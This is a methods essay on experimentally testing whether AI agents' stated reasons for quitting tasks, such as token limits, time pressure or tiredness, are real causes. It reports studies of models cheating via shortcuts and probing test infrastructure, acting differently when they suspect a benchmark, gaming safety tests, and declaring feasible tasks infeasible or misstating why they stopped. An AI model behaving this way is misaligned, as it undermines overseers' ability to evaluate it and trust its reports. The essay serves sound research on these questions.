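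The smaller shares are also uncertain. In the 50 traces that people also labelled, the judge models flagged a worry in 21.2% of those where the human consensus found none, and missed it in 20.0% of those where the humans found one. Three of the six models have a total share below that false-alarm rate, so the rate must differ between models, and the gap between Gemini's 5.1% and Sonnet 4.5's 10.7% may mean very little. The gap between either of them and Sonnet 3.7 is too large to dismiss for this reason.

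### Do overestimates make models give up?

Igbinedion and colleagues propose that a model overestimates how many tokens the answer needs, expresses concern that it won't fit, and so gives up on a problem it could have solved. They offer two main findings in support. Models that expressed this concern overestimated their token use by about 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. Accuracy was also 15.3 percentage points lower when the concern was present (95% confidence interval about 10 to 20 points), after adjusting for the model and the number of disks.

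Each model always had the largest output cap its API allowed, and the prompt didn't mention a limit. The runs therefore don't show how a model behaves when it has more or less room, or when it believes it does.

The experimenters also collected the estimates too late to test the proposed cause, which is a forecast made before or during the work. After a model had answered, they showed it the solution and asked it to count the tokens. This measures how well the model counts tokens in a text in front of it, and a model could be bad at one of these tasks and good at the other.

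Quitting early could even produce the overestimates. The measure is a ratio:

T = estimated tokens ÷ tokens actually used

Suppose a model lists the first 100 moves of a ten-disk solution and then writes that the pattern continues. At 13 tokens a move, it has used about 1,300 tokens. If it takes the question to be about the whole solution, it might correctly answer 13,300. The ratio of estimated to used tokens would then be about 10, which looks like a large overestimate only because the model stopped early.

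A few such answers could create the reported difference. If about one answer in twenty in the worried group had a ratio of 10 and the rest averaged 0.81, like the answers without the worry, the group's average would be 1.24. Igbinedion and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of values at each end, which might not be enough to prevent this. Nobody has shown that it happened, but the published figures can't rule it out. Asking for the estimate before the model starts would avoid the problem.

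The accuracy gap has a simpler difficulty. An answer that stops halfway is wrong by definition, so some of the gap may only restate that models which gave up didn't finish. The adjustment for difficulty is also incomplete. It gives each model an average ability and each disk count an average difficulty:

accuracy = constant + effect of worry + model + number of disks + error

Models start to fail at different sizes. Between six and eight disks, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 80% to 22%, while o4-mini fell from 95% to 61%. If a model mentions its limits mainly at the sizes where it is starting to fail, the regression will show an effect of worry even if there is none.

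Some of the results also fit the proposed explanation poorly. Among wrong answers, those with the worry used more tokens than those without, whereas models that quit before making a serious attempt would probably use fewer. The token count appears to include the reasoning, so the models may have reasoned for a long time and then written a short answer. In that case, the worry could have come after the models had tried and failed.

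A second task is a useful contrast because its answers can be very short. Igbinedion and colleagues asked the models for the shortest path across grids from 5 × 5 to 12 × 12, and again found much lower accuracy in responses that expressed worry about length. They estimate that the largest grid needs about 7,000 tokens, but this assumes that the model redraws the grid after every move. The prompt asked only for one direction per line, or 24 short lines. A claim that 24 lines can't fit into 60,000 tokens would be plainly wrong, so difficulty seems the more likely reason for the low accuracy. But the study only compared responses that happened to include the worry with those that didn't, so this result doesn't settle the cause either.

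### What the fine-tuning adds

Igbinedion and colleagues carried out one intervention on the model itself. They further trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on reasoning that solved the puzzle and contained no worries about length. In the main test, they trained it on problems with even numbers of disks and tested it on problems with three, five or seven.

| Disks | Worry before training | Worry after training | Solved before | Solved after |
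|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 28% | 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| 7 | 63% | 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

The worry became much rarer, even at sizes not in the training data. So a developer can train much of it away, and it isn't a fixed consequence of the model's size or context window.

Accuracy hardly changed at seven disks. If the test set again had 30 problems per size, as the percentages suggest, the worry disappeared from the traces for about nine problems, and the model solved two problems instead of one. Most of these problems were evidently too hard for this model with or without the worry about length. A developer who saw the worry in 63% of traces could have wrongly expected that removing it would recover most of the failures.

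The training may, however, have affected stopping more than success. Igbinedion and colleagues report that the trained model wrote up to 38,000 tokens in attempts that still failed, where the original often gave up. This fits the idea that something in the original model's reasoning led it to stop. It doesn't show that the cause was a belief about length, because training on whole reasoning traces can also change how a model plans, checks its work and phrases its doubts. The trained model may also no longer mention length but still expect long answers to be a problem.

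To test whether removing the traces that expressed the worry mattered, they trained another copy on correct traces both with and without the worry. At five disks, this copy solved 46.7% of the problems, far fewer than the untrained model. The filter clearly made a difference, but it may have done so by selecting shorter reasoning. Correct answers with the worry were 54% longer than those without, so the filter also removed many of the longest examples. A fairer control would train on traces with and without the worry that are the same length.

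The original model solved 3.3% of the 5 × 5 grids, which were absent from the training data. The model trained on unworried reasoning solved 30.0%, and the copy trained on all correct reasoning solved 23.3%. Most of the improvement in the model trained on unworried reasoning therefore came from training on correct solutions of any kind.

### The same task with a shortcut in view

An experimenter can also keep the difficulty the same and change something the model didn't mention. In November 2026, Goodhart Labs, which tests whether models cheat when a task gives them an easy way to, reported an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 did a mental arithmetic task that included a shortcut in some runs. The model judged the task infeasible and quit within three minutes in 12 of the 17 runs with the shortcut and 6 of the 19 without it. It worked for an average of 3.9 minutes with the shortcut and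 12.3 minutes without.

The quitting rates are 71% and 32%, a difference of 39 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with Newcombe's method for small samples, is about 6 to 62 points. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.04, but the p-value would have been 0.09 if one of the 12 runs had continued. The averages alone aren't enough to test the difference in working times, and a few very long runs could account for much of it. Goodhart Labs also had mixed results on other tasks, so the effect may be specific to this one.

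If the effect is real, the task's actual difficulty can't explain it, because the arithmetic was the same in both groups. The model's stated reason could still be true, though, because the shortcut could have changed how the model judged the task. A model that sees a quick way to cheat might infer that nobody is expected to do the sums honestly, and conclude that they are infeasible. It would then have stopped because it believed the task was too hard, but left out that the shortcut led it to that belief.

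Another possibility is that the shortcut made the model suspect a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes results from the Goodhart Labs benchmark that make this plausible. In one environment with a shortcut, Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. A model that avoids a shortcut because it suspects a trap, and also avoids long sums, could declare the task infeasible.

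peralice calls these findings very tentative, and withdrew an earlier title that described the model as paranoid. The line also told the model outright that it was in a benchmark, which is different from the model guessing so by itself. An experimenter could add the line to arithmetic runs with and without a shortcut. If suspicion is what makes the model quit, the line should raise quitting in the runs that have no shortcut.

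Neither experiment changes the cause the model cited. An experiment that did would keep the shortcut in place and make the sums easier, such as by using two-digit numbers instead of six-digit ones. The experimenter would first check that the model can do the easier sums and that it rates them as feasible when asked. If the model then quit much less often, its judgement of difficulty was a cause of the stop, even if the shortcut influenced that judgement.

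### Tasks that really are impossible

The original version of the Apple study included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and three seats, and these have no solution. With N pairs and k seats, the puzzle can be solved only if:

k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1

Three seats are therefore enough for five pairs but not for six. Lawsen pointed out that the study had scored models as failing on impossible puzzles, and wrote that they received zero for correctly recognising this. But the reply includes no output in which a model recognised it. A model that tried the puzzle and made an illegal move would also have received zero.

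Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the versions with six or more pairs, and replied that most of their models had already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the three-pair version in tests by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, so a puzzle can be too hard for one model and easy for another released in the same year. Whether a solution exists doesn't depend on the model, so a claim that "no solution exists" is easier to check than a claim that a task is too hard.

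An experimenter can also use the formula to test such a claim by changing one digit in the prompt. Suppose a model stops on a puzzle with six pairs and three seats and says that the puzzle has no solution. Three versions of the puzzle would help show whether the model had detected that it was unsolvable or had only found it hard.

| Pairs | Seats | Status | If the model detects impossibility | If the model gives up on hard puzzles |
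|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | No solution | Stops | Stops |
| 5 | 3 | Solvable but hard | Continues | Stops |
| 6 | 4 | Solvable and easy | Continues | Continues |

Adding a fourth seat makes the puzzle both possible and easy, so a model that then continues may have stopped earlier because the puzzle was impossible or because it was hard. Removing a pair is more informative because it makes the puzzle possible but leaves it hard. If the model also calls the five-pair version impossible, its claim about six pairs was true but probably wasn't based on the fact that made it true.

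Every version of the prompt should give the model the same opportunity to report that the task is impossible. Igbinedion and colleagues told their models to reply "No valid solution exists" if a puzzle had no solution, although every puzzle they set was solvable. A test that counts these replies also needs some unsolvable puzzles. Otherwise a model that never gives the reply gets a perfect score, even if it would keep working on an impossible task until it ran out of tokens.

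## Claims about time, effort and tiredness

An agent that writes "I don't have time to order the walker" could mean that a deadline is close, that it is late in the day, that the run has already gone on for a long time, or that few turns remain. Testing each meaning requires a different intervention. "Too much effort" is equally vague, and "I'm tired" is even vaguer.

| Word | What it could refer to | What an experimenter could change |
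|---|---|---|
| Time | A deadline | The stated deadline |
| Time | The hour or date | The clock or date in the prompt |
| Time | Seconds elapsed | The timestamps, or the speed of the tools |
| Time | Turns used or left | The turn limit |
| Effort | Tokens | The length of the required output |
| Effort | Tool calls | The number of calls the same work takes |
| Effort | Money | The stated price of a call |
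| Tiredness | Nothing agreed | Stand-ins such as conversation length, turn count or hour |

Sometimes the reasoning trace makes the meaning clear, for instance if the agent wrote that the clinic closes at 5:00 and it is now 4:50. If it doesn't, the experimenter has to try several rows, and a null effect in one is little evidence about the others.

### How a model can tell that time has passed

A language model has no internal clock. While it is writing, it could in principle work out the time from its own output, as *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains:

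seconds spent writing = tokens written ÷ tokens written per second

At 80 tokens a second, 24,000 tokens take five minutes. But the speed depends on the hardware, which the model can't detect, and the token count doesn't increase while the agent waits for a tool or a user.

Without outside cues, models are bad at estimating how long their tasks take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them. The median estimate was 6.1 times too high for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too high for GPT-4o. After finishing, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. In longer jobs with tools, it reported "30 seconds" for runs that had taken ten minutes.

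GPT-5 also seemed to confuse duration with difficulty. In 11 pairs of tasks, the task labelled harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 correctly identified the slower task in only two of them. The sample is small (p = 0.033), but it suggests that when an agent cites how long the remaining work will take, it may be judging by how hard the work looks. An experimenter could test this by telling the agent, truthfully, that similar jobs have taken it six minutes.

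Newer agents do much better when their transcripts contain evidence of how much time passed. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how long they had spent on 23 finished tasks. With the transcript intact, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was off by a typical factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and other explicit time cues, the factor rose to 5.38, and it was about 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Much of this error came from short multiple-choice questions. On the other tasks, the three agents were off by factors of 1.4 to 2.0.

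These agents mostly infer the time from tool durations, file dates and build logs. To make an agent believe that ten minutes have passed when sixty have, an experimenter has to change all of those records as well as the clock.

Even then, the agent may not act on the information. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tests whether agents fetch information again once it is stale. It reports that adding a note such as "2 minutes passed" to each message brought most models no closer to human judgements about whether to fetch again, and improved the rest by at most 4%. As with token counts, a manipulation check therefore has to measure behaviour too.

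### Deadlines

The best evidence that a deadline can change what models do comes from a bargaining experiment. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a chat version of GPT-5.1 negotiate a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The software deducted speaking time for each message at 150 words a minute. The agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they learned the total time only at the start, and in 97 of 300 when each message also showed the seconds remaining.

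The same model closed 98% to 100% of deals when the limit was five to nine turns instead of a number of seconds, so it could evidently bargain under a limit. Turns are easy to count in a transcript, but a turn limit also removes the penalty for long messages, so the two tasks aren't quite equivalent.

A countdown gives the agent an updated number and reminds it that there is a deadline. Sehgal and colleagues separated these effects with a message that repeated the original total every turn, which is close to a placebo edit. In that batch, GPT-5.1 closed 2.3% of deals with no reminder, 6.7% with the repeated total and 23.0% with the countdown. For this model, most of the gain depended on the changing number or something that came with it.

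In another condition, each message left out the time remaining and included only a remark that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. Agents made more deals in this condition than with the countdown. So if an agent says it stopped for lack of time, and continues when the countdown shows an hour, it may have continued only because the job seemed less urgent. An experimenter could separate the two effects by testing both a long and a short deadline, each with a calm and an urgent tone.

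These results don't predict whether time pressure makes agents abandon work. Accepting an offer completes a negotiation, but in the walker case the same pressure could make the agent either order sooner or give up. The effect also varies by model. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, closed about 31% of deals with or without the countdown when its reasoning was turned off.

Asking a model about time can change its behaviour. When Sehgal and colleagues told agents to calculate the elapsed and remaining time before each move, GPT-5.1's closure rate rose from 1.7% to 35.7%, while GPT-5-mini's fell from 16.3% to 14.3%. Questions about time, like those about tokens, should therefore be asked in copies of the run.

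### Requests to keep working

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko changed the time available in a different way. They told agents to work on a task for the whole of a set time, such as 5, 20 or 80 minutes. The agents could check a clock and stop whenever they chose. The study used 222 tasks with three durations each, for a total of 1,991 runs.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Increase in runtime when the request is 16 times longer |
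|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. It ran over 79% of the shortest requested times and stopped before 89% of the longest, typically after using about 30% of the requested time. If it had said that it stopped early for lack of time, that would have been false, because it had time left. On open-ended work, such as optimising a program, its runtime followed the requested time much more closely.

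Many of these early returns came after the task was finished, so they don't count as stopping early in the sense used here. For nearly two thirds of tasks, the score was the same at the shortest and longest requested times. But on one computer-use task, Fable 5.1 stopped with a score of 36% when the requested time was 15 minutes and reached 100% when it was 60. Each duration was run only once, so that difference could be chance.

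The instruction also set a target for how long to work, whereas a deadline sets a maximum. An agent may keep going because the user asked for an hour, which wouldn't show that a shortage of time had stopped it before. To test a claim that time was short, the experimenter should tell the agent that it may take up to an hour and should finish when the work is done.

### Effort and price

A longer run is poor evidence that an agent was willing to put in more effort, because an agent can let time pass without working. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs in which GPT-6 Astra had ended a tool-use task on time. In 11 of them the agent was still doing useful work near the end, in 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then run a command to sleep until the time was up.

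Researchers have given agents budgets in several of the units that "effort" might refer to. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, BATS sets explicit limits on tool calls, BAGEN tests whether agents can estimate the resources they still need, and Calibrate-Then-Act examines when further exploration is worth the resources it uses. These studies test planning under a budget, but checking a stated reason for stopping requires a narrower test.

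Suppose the agent says it is stopping because the walker order "would need another dozen calls, which isn't worth it". The experimenter could replay the task with a tool that submits all the same forms in one call. The agent must still fill in every form itself, or the tool would make the job easier as well as shorter. Other replays could keep the dozen calls but cut their stated price from a dollar to a cent. If the agent keeps working only when it has the single-call tool, it was responding to the number of calls rather than their price.

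An agent may also be weighing the cost against the order's value to the patient. Changing the price doesn't change that value, so a small price cut might not change the agent's decision even though its stated reason is true.

### Stopping because it is late

In 2026, many users reported that Claude was telling them to go to bed. PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026) quotes one user whose coding session Claude tried to end because "it's late" and "your work will be better after some sleep." Claude cited the hour and the user's need for rest, and did not say that it was tired itself.

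Claude often had the time wrong when it told users to go to sleep. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a user who got this advice at about 8:30 in the morning. Sam McAllister, an Anthropic employee, called the behavior "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix. People outside the company suggested that the model was repeating phrases from its training data, that hidden instructions prompted the behavior, or that a nearly full context window led the model to wrap up.

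An experimenter could separate some of these possible causes by showing the model a clock that reads either 10 a.m. or 2 a.m., in conversations that fill either a tenth or nine tenths of the context window. If the model gives bedtime advice mainly when the clock reads 2 a.m., the hour matters. If it gives the advice mainly in the long conversations, whatever the clock reads, "it's late" describes the cause poorly.

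### The "winter break" episode of December 2023

An earlier claim about the calendar was tested this way. In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that the model had become lazy and was leaving tasks unfinished. According to TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*, OpenAI replied on 8 December that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and that the change wasn't intentional. Some users guessed that the model had learned from human writing that people slow down in December.

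The developer Rob Lynch tested whether the date in the system prompt affects the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. He collected 477 answers to the same programming task with a date in May and 477 with a date in December. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of about 5% (t-test, p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷).

Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, tried to repeat the result and found no statistically significant difference. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, he also objected that the t-test assumes the lengths are normally distributed, and they weren't.

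That objection is weaker than it sounds, because averages of 477 answers are close to normally distributed unless a few answers are extremely long. Sample size probably matters more. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters, so the months differed by only a third of a standard deviation. A repeat would need about 140 answers per month to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and a smaller one could easily miss a real effect.

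The difference Lynch found could also have been real but unrelated to winter. He compared two months on one task, and perhaps any two dates would have given slightly different lengths. If he collected the May and December answers in separate batches, a change on OpenAI's servers could also have caused the gap. Running all twelve months in random order on several tasks would have dealt with both problems. The hypothesis has one positive result and one failed attempt to repeat it.

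Even if the effect was real, an answer that is 5% shorter may still be complete, and a change that small could hardly explain outright refusals. The update of 11 November is another possible cause, since it came shortly before many of the complaints.

The December explanation came from users, too. In an example that TechSpot quotes, ChatGPT was supposed to extract every product from a file. It returned a single entry as a template and said that the full extraction "would be quite lengthy". Changing the date tests the users' guess, but testing the model's own reason would have required shortening the list of products.

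### False clocks in studies of human exertion

Exercise scientists have a similar problem with people, whose endurance might depend on how long they have worked or on how long they think they have. Some have used rigged clocks to separate the two. *Effects of Deception on Exercise Performance* describes an experiment by Morton in which people cycled to exhaustion three times, with a clock that was accurate, 10% fast or 10% slow. They gave up at about the same clock reading each time, so they rode longest with the slow clock. The paper also describes a study of false feedback about load, in which people given mislabelled weights lifted about 20 pounds more than they believed was their maximum.

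Deception studies have had mixed results. *Secret clock manipulation affects time-to-task failure during high-intensity exercise* (De Vrijer and Bishop, 2009) also reports rides to exhaustion with an altered clock, but it had only eight participants. In at least one such experiment, riders lasted longer with the fast clock than with the slow one, the reverse of Morton's result. Other deception studies have found no effect on performance.

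Tests of riding to exhaustion are confounded because a rider may simply be trying to match their previous time on the clock. Matta, Duclay and colleagues (2026) removed that goal in *Perceived Time Shapes Physical Fatigue Accumulation and Its Neural Oscillatory Correlates*. In each of four sessions, 24 people tensed a thigh muscle 100 times at a fixed, fairly low force. Each contraction lasted 10 or 12 seconds, and the clock showed 10 or 12, in all four combinations. Electrical activity in the muscle normally rises as it tires. It rose more slowly during the 12-second contractions when the clock showed 10, but showing 12 during the 10-second contractions made no detectable difference.

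This is the same crossed design as the one for actual and displayed token limits, and its results show why an experimenter should move the displayed figure in both directions. A model might keep working when its clock runs slow but not stop any sooner when it runs fast. Matta and colleagues also kept the difference between displayed and actual time small, and no participant reported noticing it. But they did not measure during the task how much time people thought had passed, so they inferred what people believed from the clock, without a manipulation check.

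The two measures of fatigue also gave different results. Maximum strength, measured before and after the session, showed no effect of real or displayed time, perhaps because the sessions differed too little in total work. So even in people, the effect of a false clock on "fatigue" can depend on which measure the experimenter uses.

### Testing tiredness without knowing what it is

An experimenter can vary only stand-ins for a model's tiredness, and these tend to change together. A long conversation usually has more turns, more elapsed time and less room left in the context window. The experimenter can vary length alone by adding unrelated text and enlarging the window by the same amount, or vary turns alone by splitting the same text into more messages. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* separates turns from elapsed time by grouping conversations by whether their time gaps average three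 minutes or three days, then comparing short and long conversations within each group.

As a rough counterpart to the strength test, the experimenter could also give copies of the run the same small problem after 10 calls and after 60. If the later copies do worse and stop more often, the model has something in common with a tired person. The cause could still be old material in the context interfering with the model's work, and whether to call that tiredness is partly a choice of words.

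Suppose instead that the agent stops in 70% of replays whatever the length, the number of turns or the hour, even when the experimenter makes all three favourable at once. With enough replays, this is evidence against each of those factors as a cause of the stop. It can't refute "I'm tired", because that claim doesn't specify a quantity, and someone could always propose another. For the same reason, a developer can't tell from the claim what to fix, so it is better to test causes the agent didn't mention, such as the supplier's paperwork.

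The experimenter should also count how often the agent mentions tiredness. If it does so more often after 60 calls, or at 2 a.m., but stops no more often, then the number of calls or the time of day affects the agent's explanation but not whether it stops.

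## How prompt wording can produce or hide an effect

To change what an agent believes about its budget, an experimenter usually adds a line to the prompt, such as "You have 900,000 tokens left." If the agent then stops less often, the experimenter can conclude that it had been stopping because it believed it was short of tokens, but only if the line changed nothing else that affects stopping, and even a short line can change many things.

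### What else one sentence can change

The agent that stops before ordering the walker cites a shortage of tokens. A new line mentioning 900,000 tokens might correct its belief about the budget, but it might also work as permission, because someone who mentions that many tokens presumably doesn't mind a long run. An agent that had stopped because it expected the user to want something brief would then carry on, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had stopped because of the budget. The control is an encouraging sentence with no number in it, like Cognition's reminders to Devin.

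The line also draws attention to the token budget. An agent that hadn't been tracking its tokens may start to, and may wrap up sooner as a result. This could hide a real effect of the reassuring number, which would encourage the agent to continue. Comparing the real line with a placebo edit in the same form and position removes the effect of merely mentioning tokens.

An agent may also read the line as an instruction to use the tokens, and keep working for that reason. Or it may suspect a test because the announcement seems out of place in the middle of a patient's case. The table lists some lines an experimenter could compare.

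| Condition | Line added to the prompt | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Large budget | "You have 900,000 tokens left." | |
| Small budget | "You have 5,000 tokens left." | An effect of mentioning any figure |
| Placebo edit | "Your token budget has not changed." | An effect of mentioning tokens |
| Encouragement | "Please see this case through to the end." | An effect of permission or instruction |
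| Irrelevant counter | "You have 900,000 kilobytes of storage left." | An effect of any large, generous number |

### An example with only 2 points left for the budget

Suppose an experimenter replays the walker case 200 times in each of three conditions, with these invented results:

| Line added | Replays that stopped early |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Large budget | 40% |
| Encouragement without a number | 42% |

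Without the third row, the budget would appear to reduce stopping by 20 percentage points. Encouragement alone reduces it by 18, which leaves only 2 points for the budget. The 95% confidence interval for those 2 points is:

0.02 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60/200 + 0.42 × 0.58/200) = 0.02 ± 0.10

The budget could therefore account for a reduction of about 12 points, or for none. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,060 replays in each condition. Controls like this need many replays because the experimenter has to measure a small difference between two lines that both work.

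Encouragement can also change a belief that the experimenter meant to leave alone. An agent that reads "please see this case through to the end" may infer that it has enough tokens to do so. As a manipulation check, the experimenter can ask copies of the agents how many tokens remain. If copies of the encouraged agents say 100,000 and copies of the others say 8,000, the encouragement may have worked by convincing the agents that they were not short of tokens, and their stated reason for stopping could still be right.

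A better comparison gives every agent the encouragement and varies only the number. Suppose 58% stop when told "You have 5,000 tokens left" and 40% stop when the figure is 900,000. Changing the number then shifts the stopping rate by 18 points, even though adding the large number to the encouragement seemed to have almost no effect. Encouraged agents that saw no figure had apparently acted as if they had plenty of tokens left.

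### What the model fills in for itself

A change to a prompt can also alter facts that the prompt never mentions. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, play a customer in a grocery store. They varied the price of 40 products from zero to twice the usual price, then asked the model for details they had left out. At higher prices, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and more days until the product expired.

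In real shops, those things may well go together. But Gui and Toubia wanted to know what happens when a researcher changes only the price, and the model responded as though it had merely observed the price. This is the barometer problem again, but here the model makes the mistake, which then carries into the researcher's results. The simulated demand was also implausible, because customers' willingness to buy first rose and then fell as the price increased. The 991 people who answered a similar survey were less willing to buy at higher prices.

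The same experiment works better with people because the price a researcher sets can't change what a real shopper last bought. The model infers a simulated shopper's entire past from the prompt, which includes the price, so changing the price can also change that past.

Gui and Toubia studied models that imitate people, so applying their result to an agent doing its own job is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable, since the agent also has to guess much of what it hasn't been told. It might infer from a budget of 900,000 tokens that the case is unusually complicated or that the user expects a very thorough job. An experimenter can adapt Gui and Toubia's check by giving copies of the agent different budgets and having each complete a sentence such as "The user expects this case to take about __ actions." If the answers rise with the budget, changing the budget line also changes what the agent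 assumes about the task.

Stating the missing facts, the obvious remedy, can distort the behaviour in another way. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a rival to Coca-Cola in the prompt, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers are less attentive and care about other things. In another test, they gradually raised the number of facts about each simulated person from 14 to 30. The predictions improved at first and then got worse, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to facts that people normally ignore.

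Adding "this case needs about 30,000 tokens" to the walker agent's prompt would keep it from guessing the size of the case from its budget. It would also encourage the agent to compare that figure with its budget, which it might never have done on its own. The agent could then stop with a budget of 25,000 tokens and continue with 35,000, even if tokens had played no part in the original stop.

Gui and Toubia's preferred solution is to tell the model how the experiment works. They revised the prompt to explain that the price was random, give its range and ask the model to predict the customer's answer. This reduced the average error for every GPT model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. However, the revision also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement may have come from that change, which is the same kind of wording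 problem the paper is about.

Explaining the experiment is riskier in a study of stopping, because the agent itself is being studied and may behave differently if it learns it is in an experiment. A compromise is to explain where the token budget comes from without calling it an experiment, with a statement such as "This platform assigns token budgets at random, and they don't depend on the case." The statement is true if the experimenter really does assign budgets at random, and it can appear in every condition.

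### Varying the wording, the amount and the direction

Any one sentence may have an effect that its paraphrases lack. The experimenter can write several versions of the budget line, give each one a small and a large number, and treat the versions as a sample of the ways to express the same fact. Suppose eight versions reduce stopping by 31, 27, 24, 22, 18, 12, 5 and −3 percentage points, with 100 replays at each number. The average is 17 points. The margin of error should depend on how much the versions differ:

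standard error = s / √m = 11.6 / √8 = 4.1 points

Here s is the standard deviation across versions and m is the number of versions. With so few versions, the 95% confidence interval is about 7 to 27 points. If the experimenter pooled all 1,600 replays and ignored the wording, the interval would be about 12 to 22 points, which is too narrow for a claim about wordings in general. An experimenter who had used only one version might have reported a benefit of 31 points or no benefit.

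Another check is to test several different token budgets in the prompt. If the agent needs about 30,000 tokens and stops because it believes it has fewer, it should stop often at 5,000 and 20,000, less often above 30,000, and about equally often at 140,000 and 900,000, because both are more than enough. If it stops less often at 900,000 than at 140,000, it is probably responding to how generous the number sounds or to what the number suggests about the job. The drop around 30,000 may be gradual, since agents are unlikely to estimate their needs exactly.

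The experimenter should also test both a large and a small remaining budget. Suppose 60% of replays stop when the prompt doesn't mention a budget, and 40% stop when it says 900,000 tokens remain. If 75% stop at 5,000 tokens, the agent is responding to the amount. If only 45% stop at 5,000, most of the reduction came from mentioning a budget at all, because a nearly empty budget also kept agents working. A stopping rate of 60% at 5,000 would be less informative, because a small number tells an agent nothing new if it already believed it was short of tokens.

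It often helps to change a value the harness already displays and leave the prose alone. When a counter keeps the same place and format in every run and only its digits change, an agent is less likely to read those digits as a request. Experimenters can also use this approach when an agent says it stopped because it was too late to call the clinic. They can change the clock, which avoids the reassuring tone of "there is no hurry". However, an agent can still infer from a large number on a counter that the job is large, and a counter can make an agent attend to limits it would otherwise ignore.

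### How much one line can do

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, describes the effect of adding a sentence to the prompt that tells the model it owns and maintains the code it is working on and can decide its design. On small coding tasks, the model merged duplicated code in under 10% of runs without the sentence and about 75% with it, even though the sentence doesn't mention duplicated code. The model evidently inferred what an owner would do, or what the user wanted from an owner, and an agent could draw similar conclusions from a sentence about its budget.

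The same wording can also affect models differently. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. One set didn't mention cheating, another told the models to solve the task legitimately, and the strictest listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest wording, but four models cheated more. The kind of cheating also changed, with less searching for published solutions and more probing of the test's infrastructure.

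Those four increases may be partly chance. The study's 1,518 runs amount to one for each combination of model, task and instructions, so each model had only 23 runs under each wording. One extra case of cheating therefore raises a model's rate by more than 4 percentage points. Still, in a study of stopping, an average across models could hide the effect of a line in the prompt that kept some models working and led others to quit. If a wording changes the reasons a model gives but not how often it stops, a count of stops alone won't show the change.

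### When the model suspects a test

A line about budgets can also affect stopping by making the model take the prompt for a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The model might then work harder than usual, or it might treat the task as a trick and give up.

When peralice started a prompt with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", Claude Fable 5.2's use of a shortcut fell from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's behaviour barely changed.

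peralice did the work in a couple of days, and cost limited the comparison to one line, chosen because it had been the most telling of several in an earlier test. The environment was also an obvious trap, unlike most ordinary work. On a more ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaws. A similar line could therefore have much less influence on a realistic job like ordering a walker. The comparison with no line also leaves open whether the model responded to the idea of a benchmark or to the mention of its behaviour, which it could have read as a hint to behave well. A placebo such as "This environment is part of a collection that agents use" would help to separate these.

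Developers have measured how often their models recognise tests, but have published much less about how this changes what the models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's automated tests, and another model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tested model had privately treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

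As cheema points out, the system card barely estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% therefore doesn't show whether an experiment on stopping would find too many early stops or too few. The transcripts also come from artificial scenarios, so the share could be much lower in ordinary use.

Other models besides Claude have this problem. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. One of them, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

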